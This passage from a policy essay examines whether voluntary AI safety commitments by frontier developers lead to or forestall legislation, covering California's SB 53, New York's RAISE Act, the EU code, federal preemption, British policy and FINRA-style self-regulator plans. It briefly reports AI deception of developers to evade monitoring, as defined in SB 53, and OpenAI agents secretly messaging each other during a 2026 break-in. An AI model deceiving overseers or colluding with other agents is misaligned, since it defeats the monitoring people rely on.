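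Christiano's defence was that outsiders can criticise a concrete policy more easily than a promise to be careful, because they can try to show that its published thresholds are too loose. In the discussion below the post, he added that critics could start pressuring companies at once and use the gaps they found to argue for stricter rules.

Some participants thought the result would depend on whether the companies were sincere. Another commenter replied that motives mattered less than whether a particular policy made good legislation easier or harder to pass. A weak measure wastes the opportunity if legislators will act only once, but it is worth having if small measures make people readier for larger ones. The commenter believed the latter.

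Malhotra and colleagues' experiments support the more pessimistic view of modest programmes. The American toy safety standard offers some support for the optimists, since it began as a voluntary document and became mandatory more than 30 years later. But that is a long time by the standards of AI, and parents could see many of the hazards of toys for themselves.

Critics can also affect the outcome. A commenter who mostly agreed with Christiano worried that if people criticised only the companies that had published policies, the rest would learn to say as little as possible. The commenter suggested that critics of a policy also name the prominent companies without one and say that having none is worse. Published rankings that include companies without frameworks now routinely make this comparison.

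In the same debate, Christiano wrote that very good policies, well implemented, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. When a commenter doubted this, he explained that he was imagining international regulation as well as company policies, so his figure is not an estimate of what companies could achieve voluntarily. Even after some persuasion, the commenter thought the cut would be closer to a fifth. Both figures are personal judgements.

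Anthropic's revision of its policy in February 2026 is awkward for those who expect self-governance to lead to statute. Federal rules had not followed quickly enough, and the company gave their absence as one reason for withdrawing part of its voluntary commitments.

### What capture would look like

The commenter's worry about capture was a prediction. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how capture might happen. The experts mainly feared that it would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some policy goals too heavily. Wei and colleagues then counted the interviews in which experts identified each channel of influence.

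| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The Forum's policy against lobbying addresses advocacy, which came second. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials consider important, came first and does not require lobbying. An industry body can do it by publishing definitions, convening experts and telling a congressional committee which obstacles it sees. Information management is also relevant, because the Forum's reporting scheme lets developers share the details of their weakest points with only a small group, often for good security reasons.

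The counts record what 17 interviewed experts considered likely or had noticed, not how often each channel changed a law. A channel they rarely mentioned could still be powerful. Media capture, for example, would be hard for interviewees to notice if it worked well.

Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stricter transparency and ethics rules, greater access to policymaking for civil society, and procedural safeguards. Several of these would also address Schmidt's argument, since better-informed officials would need to rely less on the companies. The AI Safety Fund falls short of the recommendation for independent funding because the Forum now manages research money that its members helped provide.

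Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common were influencing public debate and knowledge, and avoiding existing law by breaching antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour rules or reading them contentiously. The most frequent accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

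Schmidt's complaint about restrictive rules and Anderljung and colleagues' warning about premature ones both resemble the first of those arguments. An argument can suit a company and still be correct, so listing such arguments doesn't show that any of them is false. Legislators can use the list to see which claims they should check against evidence from people who don't work for the industry.

### Rules that favour the largest companies

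Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, used the concern about capture to argue against strict regulation in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which he wrote in July 2023 partly as a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*. He argued that if frontier models become as powerful as their developers say, licences and close surveillance of development would give that power to the few organisations able to obtain permission. Everyone else would lose the chance to study the models, compete with them or defend themselves. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and leave model development open.

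Fixed costs are one reason to take this seriously. Suppose a licence cost $10 million (an invented figure) in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is about 0.03% of what Microsoft spent on research and development in the year to June 2024, but a fifth of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million on research. A large company might welcome a rule that cost it money if the rule cost its smaller rivals far more in proportion.

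Anderljung and colleagues had conceded much of this, writing that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and that lawmakers should actively counter the effect. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers, input from a wide range of interest groups, and limits on officials moving between the regulator and the companies. Thresholds can also exempt most small firms, as the American thresholds based on training computation do for now.

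Regulating use, as Howard prefers, works when the law can reach the person who misuses a model and the harm is small enough to punish afterwards. Both conditions may fail if someone uses a freely available model to release a pathogen. The uncensored copy of Llama 2 shows how quickly users can remove a model's safeguards once they can download it. Openness benefits researchers and small companies, so a sensible rule would have to distinguish models whose release could cause mass harm from the great majority whose release could not.

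His objection also applies to the route that Anderljung and colleagues recommended. If legislators turn the leading companies' practices into law, those companies will already have paid for the required staff and procedures, and newcomers will have to catch up. A Forum standard could therefore harm competition more as a statute than as a voluntary paper. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring results, such as a limit on how much a model may help a novice with a dangerous task, and letting each developer choose how to achieve them. They would then need a way to measure those results that did not depend on the companies' own claims.

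## What became of binding rules after 2023

The table covers the main attempts at binding rules for frontier AI since the Forum's launch. It shows whether legislators borrowed from what companies were already doing, which would suggest that self-governance leads to legislation, and whether opponents cited the same practices as a reason to do without a law, which would suggest that it helps prevent legislation. Because both can happen to one bill, the table also shows which side the Forum's members took. That last column covers only the member companies because the Forum has a policy against lobbying.

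| Rule and outcome | Did drafters borrow from voluntary practice? | Did opponents cite voluntary practice against it? | What did Forum members do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110: Biden signed it in October 2023, Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Yes, from the tests companies had promised in July 2023 | Not prominently; they called it a burden on innovation | Microsoft welcomed it; a trade group that includes Amazon, Google and Meta attacked it |
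| California's SB 1047: the governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Yes, but it went well beyond that practice | Some argued the reverse, that safety practice was too immature to put into law | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended bill |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: published in July 2025 | Yes, very closely | No; Meta objected that the code went further than the law behind it | Five signed; Meta refused |
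| California's SB 53: the governor signed it in September 2025 | Yes, and the law acknowledges it | In part; OpenAI wanted voluntary agreements to count as compliance | Anthropic supported it; trade groups that include other members opposed it or sought changes |
| New York's RAISE Act: the governor signed it in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 | Yes, largely by way of California's law | Not prominently; they objected to separate state rules | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version |
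| Federal preemption of state AI laws: several attempts in 2025 and 2026, none of them enacted | Partly; the 2025 version set no safety standards at all | Here the supporters did, offering voluntary testing in place of state law | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for the 2025 version; Anthropic opposed it |

### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed the executive order that the White House had been drafting when the companies made their commitments that July. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself create new duties for companies, so this one relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and what their red-team tests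 had found. The order named the risks that a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws or replicate itself, all of which resembled items in the July commitments.

Within about three months, a promise to test had become a duty to report. This is the earliest support in the record for the idea that voluntary promises were a first step toward binding rules. But the order only required companies to disclose results, and did not stop them from releasing a model that had done badly.

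Biden's executive order was also easy to remove. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the companies' reports quarterly. In a July 2023 fact sheet archived by AGORA, the Biden White House had said it would pursue bipartisan legislation, but none passed. No regulations replaced the companies' voluntary promises, so the promises remained in place after the binding rule was gone, at least on paper.

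### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill, SB 1047 would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to help issue guidance, update the bill's scope and set auditing standards. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training and be able to shut a model down completely. Wiener now describes SB 1047 as a liability law, according to *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

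Wiener argued at the time that the bill only asked large developers to do what they had already committed to doing. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI wrote that frontier AI needed federal rules rather than a patchwork of state ones. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Three months earlier, all four companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. A company can still have good reasons to resist a law requiring what it has promised, since a law exposes it to lawsuits and official oversight and leaves it less freedom to change course. But Wiener's argument shows that legislators can try to hold companies to their voluntary promises.

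Several Democratic members of Congress from California also urged a veto, partly because methods for testing AI safety were still in their infancy. Anderljung and colleagues had worried about locking immature methods into law, and that concern helped to defeat the bill. Newsom gave other reasons when he vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He thought that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not say that voluntary practice made a law unnecessary, so his stated reasons are weak evidence that self-governance prevents legislation, although they may not have been his only reasons.

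After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a new approach. Their June 2025 report endorsed no bill but recommended a policy of "trust, but verify", according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow the report, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

#### What SB 53 took from the companies

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) explicitly builds on voluntary practice. Its findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks" as a best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public. Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of corporate promises into accountability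 that the state can enforce.

The strictest duties apply to developers that pass the 10^26 threshold and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of its weights and the risks of using models internally. The law sets no capability thresholds and prescribes no safeguards, so a company can comply by following a lax framework.

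The law nevertheless makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework or to make a materially false statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule on false statements goes further than the federal ban on deceptive practices, which covers only claims that could mislead consumers. The maximum fine, however, is $1 million, less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue.

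California's law makes it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but a company can still rewrite its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The rule permits changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect, to drop its unconditional promise to pause.

The law could give the Forum some legal weight, because a framework must describe how the developer approaches incorporating "industry-consensus best practices", alongside national and international standards. The law does not define that phrase, and papers agreed by six leading developers are an obvious candidate. If the papers counted, members and any other large developer would have to address them in public, even if only to explain why they did not follow them, whereas members could ignore a purely voluntary paper.

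#### What legislators removed

The Assembly committee listed the amendments that legislators had made to meet opponents' concerns. They:

- dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030;
- raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
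- let developers send summaries of the risks of internal models to the state in confidence, instead of publishing their assessments.

Under the changed rules on incident reporting, stolen weights or loss of control of a model count as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophe also counts. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Only deception by a model is reportable without any harm. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might qualify, because OpenAI's agents exchanged messages when they were supposed to work separately.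 It might not, because the agents were taking a hacking test, and the meanings of "deception" and "materially greater risk" are open to dispute. Near misses of the kind that the Forum wants companies to share voluntarily would often not have to be reported.

From 1 January 2027, the law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to give legislators an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. The Forum's private channel has no equivalent.

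Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, opposed it, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators made changes. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions after the last amendments. Companies can avoid taking a public position by letting a trade association object for them, so the record probably understates members' resistance.

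OpenAI made the clearest attempt to replace state law with voluntary practice. In August 2025 it asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, both of which are optional. Legislators allowed a much narrower version. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this route but fails to meet the federal standard breaks the California act, so an optional federal document could become binding on any company that relied on it.

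### New York follows

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its strongest provision would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53. Rijo notes that the amended act uses the same computation and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an oversight office. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and lowered the largest fine to $3 million.

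OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result while asking for a federal law. But Leading the Future, a political fund that a co-founder of OpenAI helped finance, chose the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target while he was running for Congress.

Both states' bills lost the provisions that would have let outsiders judge whether a model was safe enough, and kept those requiring companies to publish what the leading ones already published. Supporters of the first-step view can point out that the laws exist, that they bind companies such as xAI that never joined the Forum, and that legislators can tighten them. Critics can answer that voluntary practice set the maximum the laws require as well as the minimum. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues would lead one to expect this outcome, since modest programmes reduced people's support for much stricter rules, but ordinary lobbying could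 have produced the same laws.

### The European code

Europe took the steps in a different order, first deciding to regulate and then asking for help with the details. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, with comments from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began to apply.

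The code's safety chapter asks signatories for a framework with defined levels of risk, safeguards tied to them, and outside evaluation. Most of this is similar to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies. When METR updated its comparison of company frameworks in December 2025, it set relevant passages from the code and SB 53 beside the companies' own. Wiener's office points out that companies make their disclosures under the EU act privately to a government agency, while disclosures under California's law are less detailed but public.

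Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. Signing gives a company a ready-made way to show that it complies, while a company that does not sign must persuade the European Commission by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Meta, also a Forum member, refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI, which is not a member, signed only the safety chapter, the part closest to the Forum's work. Forum members evidently agree on good practice, but not all will accept the same practice from a regulator.

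The result, including its penalties, is close to what Anderljung and colleagues had recommended. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But voluntary practice shaped only the content of the European rules. Legislators had been working on the AI Act since 2021 and would presumably have passed it without the Forum or an existing framework to copy.

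### Federal preemption

The main American effort to remove binding rules has sought to block state laws through federal power. Voluntary practice played a larger part in that effort than in any campaign against a single bill. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies could join a voluntary partnership with the government, which would include testing their models, and receive relief from state AI laws in return.

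The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting a federal safety standard. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to agree. Amodei opposed the measure in the New York Times as "far too blunt an instrument". He wanted a federal transparency law and argued that companies which already published their safety policies might stop doing so as the commercial stakes rose. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and a later attempt to attach one to the annual defence bill also failed.

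In December 2025 Trump tried to override state AI laws without Congress by ordering the Department of Justice to challenge them in court. Only a valid federal law or regulation can displace a state statute, so the order could not do so directly. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House (2026) also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. If Congress adopted it unchanged, companies would face fewer binding rules than they do now.

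A draft bill of June 2026, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a more balanced exchange. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would write existing federal programmes into law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. In return, states could not apply their own laws on AI development for three years.

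For frontier safety alone, preempting state laws for three years might have been a good trade, because California had dropped its audits. It was a worse trade for people who relied on the states to protect them from other harms. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group thought it did too little even about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

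### Washington in late 2026

Trump signed an order in June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

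Neither side in the 2023 debate had predicted this. The government applied an old export-control statute to a dispute about safety. That also changed what "voluntary" means, because a company that has watched a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks will think hard before refusing a request for early access. In the nuclear industry, the threat of a shutdown by the NRC made peer review work. But the NRC publishes its standards, whereas The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If companies cannot predict what will be penalized, they may obey the government without knowing what to make safer.

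#### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, after the Hugging Face break-in and public calls from several chief executives for a slower pace, Trump announced a new set of commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give enough authority to the staff responsible, bring in outside auditors and have an independent board committee review progress. Amazon and Microsoft, both Forum members, were not part of the agreement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

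The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration published the following, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
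| Say publicly which technical safeguards it will build, and when | December 2026 |
| Put baseline company rules for those safeguards into effect | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises | January 2027 |

These are better promises than those of 2023, because by February anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But they set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the board meeting is only an aim. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which seems more accurate.

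The accord is the strongest evidence that voluntary commitments can take the place of a statute. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump still opposes while Congress is deadlocked. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", much as the Biden White House had called its own commitments a first step three years earlier. Yet the accord did not necessarily prevent a law, since the president's opposition and a divided Congress already made one unlikely that autumn. Open Magazine also reported that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

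Voluntary promises can also go further than the law after a shock. California legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 to satisfy its opponents, and about a year later four Forum members promised Trump that they would hire auditors. But SB 53 would have required the audits to continue even if the companies no longer found them convenient.

#### The Congress of 2027

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and companies and their founders have already begun offering proposals. In November, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. His proposal goes far beyond anything California or New York enacted. OpenAI published its own proposals, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates sent Congress a seven-point plan that included a standalone AI regulator. Others would prefer a supervised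 self-regulator to a new agency.

A bill would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Republicans may also insist on federal preemption, which House Democrats refused in June even when it came with mandatory audits. A narrow bill that wrote the accord's audits into law would be the easiest to draft, because the companies have already agreed to the substance and would find it awkward to oppose. It is uncertain whether they would support the bill if it included serious fines, given how several of them responded to SB 1047.

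### Britain without a statute

Britain shows how much voluntary cooperation can achieve when companies work with a capable public body. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it has not passed such a law since winning the election. Instead, the government relies on the AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, which tests models with the companies' consent and has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

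Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model and depends on developers' goodwill, and they think its access has come under threat. In October 2026 the institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. This is almost the same first-step argument that was made three years earlier, and standards are still some way off.

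Members of Parliament have become less patient. After the Hugging Face break-in, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October another committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns and then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

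The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute but lists ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of statutory access to models, of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to halt a release. It notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public bodies and companies assess safety differently. If the institute found that a model gave novices substantial help with a pathogen and the company disagreed, the company could release the model the next day without breaking any British rule. The institute would have to consider whether it might lose access to the next model if it protested publicly.

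The committee wants legislation and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, among other measures. But the next British initiative, which came within about two weeks, was also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

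Britain's record fits the view that cooperation prevents legislation, since ministers who already see models early have less reason to fight for the legal power to demand access. Another plausible explanation is that most leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British law that annoyed them could lead them to withdraw early access. The committee noted that these companies are outside British jurisdiction.

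### Why the record cannot isolate the Forum

These cases don't show what legislators would have done without the Forum. Economists could study Responsible Care by comparing thousands of chemical plants, some inside the program and some outside it at the same time. After 2023 there was only one federal government and one California legislature to study, and both dealt with the frontier AI companies while the Forum existed.

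Other developments around the time of the Forum's founding could also have had the same effects. The White House commitments and the first company frameworks both came before the Forum had published anything. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature credits the major developers, not an industry body. California would probably have had frameworks to copy without the Forum, though perhaps less consistent ones. The largest change in American policy, the revocation of Biden's order, resulted from an election.

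Timing also makes it hard to judge how voluntary schemes affect legislation. Companies tend to organise when they fear a law, so schemes and bills often appear together even if neither causes the other. If a scheme does head off a law, it may do so before anyone introduces a bill, which leaves little evidence of the effect.

Duball notes that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions, which lie outside the Forum's work. Voters encounter chatbots every day and have never seen an AI-assisted pathogen, so legislators had an obvious reason to begin with chatbots. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that frontier safety got fewer laws because it had a voluntary scheme.

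Letters and drafts would be better evidence than finished laws of whether the Forum's work headed off binding rules or contributed to them. The Assembly committee attributed the cuts in SB 53 to "opposition concerns" in general. A letter from a company asking legislators to drop the audits because the Forum's work made them unnecessary would be direct evidence that this work helped head off regulation. If a drafter's note cited a Forum paper as the model for a clause, that would be evidence that the Forum contributed to binding rules.

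## The 2026 plans for a self-regulator modelled on FINRA

Several people in and around the industry have proposed a supervised self-regulator as a middle option between voluntary promises and a new government agency. At least five versions appeared between April and September 2026. All borrow from FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokerage firms, but some copy much more of it than others.

### How FINRA works

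Mark Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that a company can choose the stock exchange where it lists its shares, and so whose rules it follows, but every brokerage firm has to belong to FINRA to trade. Thomas was a Harvard Law School student when he wrote the article, which made the earliest of the five proposals.

FINRA writes the rules on how firms supervise their staff, keep records and treat customers. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can reverse them within 60 days. Larger changes need public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself, though Thomas notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) that it rarely does.

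Suppose a firm has been selling risky bonds to retired people as if they were savings accounts. FINRA would deal with it roughly like this:

1. Its examiners find the sales while inspecting the firm's records.
2. Its investigators collect evidence, and the firm can settle or contest the case.
3. If FINRA finds a violation, it can fine the firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently.
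4. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

A permanent bar from FINRA ends a firm's business as a broker, because the firm has no other body to join. A company that left the Frontier Model Forum could keep building and selling models.

| | FINRA | The Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Voluntary, and the Forum chooses whom to admit |
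| Rules | Binding, and the SEC can change them | Advice that members may ignore |
| Checks | Regular examinations and investigations | None |
| Penalties | Fines, repayment, suspension, permanent bars | No published penalties |
| Appeal | Within FINRA, then the SEC, then the courts | Nothing to appeal |
| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from the industry | Six directors, all employees of member companies |
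| Yearly income | About $1.3 billion | About $3 million |

FINRA's income averages roughly $400,000 for each of its more than 3,000 firms, less than the $500,000 that each Forum member appears to pay. FINRA can afford its examiners because it has so many members. A self-regulator for a dozen AI developers would have to charge each of them far more, since Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. A hypothetical staff of 200 such engineers would cost each company about $17 million a year. The largest developers could easily afford that, so money is not the main obstacle.

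### Five designs

Thomas called the Forum a "proto-SRO" and wanted to turn it into a real self-regulatory organisation (SRO). Under his April proposal, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join the Forum. The agency would then recognise the Forum as the industry's self-regulator. Each company would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

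Google followed on 25 June with a proposal for a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes that the FARO eventually set substantive safety standards, drawing partly on guidelines from the Forum. Until those standards were in place, auditors would check once a year whether each company had followed its own published framework. A company could correct problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence.

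It is unclear how much of this Google wants to be compulsory. The paper praises bodies that enforce binding rules, but Kent Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as "voluntary" when he introduced the paper. The paper's precedents also vary widely, from FINRA, which can bar brokers from the industry, to the American Medical Association, which does not license doctors (state medical boards do).

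Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It proposed a standards body that would test the most capable models before release, first by agreement and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. He said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body working "before year-end". Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised his recommendations.

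Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the government. The new regulator would report to the SEC, according to the story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. Financial firms worried about AI-assisted hacking would help AI companies set the standards. Their involvement would have been a useful check, at least on cyber risks, because banks are among the likely victims. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan.

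The last of the five is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly intend to set up without the government.

| Design | Who must join | Who appoints the board | Who tests models | What follows a failure | Which agency supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted Forum (April) | Every company above thresholds in a statute | Companies fill one seat each; the agency approves independent directors | Companies run tests that the SRO prescribes; the SRO or outside auditors check | Further safeguards or no release; for defiance, suspension of the model, fines or a ban | A new one |
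| FARO (June) | Developers of frontier models, at first those above 10^26 operations | Not stated; it would mix independent and industry directors | Companies, with outside auditors checking procedure at first and models later | Not stated | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Nobody at first; later, developers of any model that meets its benchmarks | Not stated; it would include technical experts and open-source representatives | The body, with federal agencies and US national laboratories | Not stated at first; later, no release in the United States | A federal overseer, not named |
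| Bessent plan (July) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | The SEC |
| Standards Authority (September) | Undecided | Not reported | Outside testers; the Authority's own role is undecided | Not reported | None |

Only Thomas's plan sets out escalating penalties. In his example, a model scores above a threshold on the Forum's biological test, so its developer must submit the results of further tests before release. If the results are bad, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend it and impose fines, and the supervising agency can sue if the Forum does nothing.

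#### How Thomas revised his plan

Thomas added detail to his design in July. He now preferred that the companies elect a few industry governors rather than hold one seat each, which would make the board too large and let a single firm push rules that suited it. In April he had wanted a new supervisory agency that left alone the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing testing centre in the Commerce Department. By July he thought a new agency would take too long and wanted to build the supervisor around CAISI. He thought the SEC knew more than anyone about supervising self-regulators but lacked the expertise and security clearances to judge biological or cyber threats.

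He also wanted the supervisor, rather than the industry body, to decide which companies count as frontier developers. Those companies would pay for compliance and vote on the rules, so the established companies would be tempted to set the definition in their own favour. Hassabis would let the standards body decide by choosing the benchmarks that define a frontier model.

Google, Hassabis and Thomas all want the rules to cover foreign models. Thomas would make foreign developers follow the rules without giving them a vote, and would bar American cloud companies from offering a foreign model until the self-regulator had certified it. For models that anyone can download, the duty would fall on whoever deploys them. An American bank that wanted to use a free Chinese model would have to choose one from an official register and attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. A student running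 the same model on a home computer would probably escape notice, as Thomas more or less concedes.

### One model through Hassabis's design

Suppose a company plans to release a new model on 31 March, while the scheme is still voluntary.

1. **Submission.** The company gives the standards body access on 1 March. Hassabis proposed review "up to 30 days before release", so a company could also submit its model a week before the launch.
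2. **Classification.** The body checks the model against its frontier benchmarks. A model that falls short is exempt.
3. **Testing.** The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to find out whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It might also test whether the model tries to get round its safeguards or deceive people, and whether humans can read the model's reasoning.
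4. **Result.** The tests show that the model gives novices significant help in growing a dangerous virus. The company can add safeguards and ask for another test, or it can release the model on 31 March regardless.
5. **After release.** The company works with the body to repair any critical weakness that comes to light.

Hassabis did not say what the body should do if the company chose to release the model, or whether it would publish the result. Publication would be the obvious sanction, since customers and legislators could see that the company had released the model against the evidence. Without publication, the outcome would still depend on the company's own judgement.

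Hassabis wrote that once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a pass would become a condition of release in the US market. The company in the example would then have to fix its model and resubmit it, delaying its release past 31 March. Hassabis set no deadline for the body's decision and described no way to appeal, both of which would matter to a company unable to sell a finished model.

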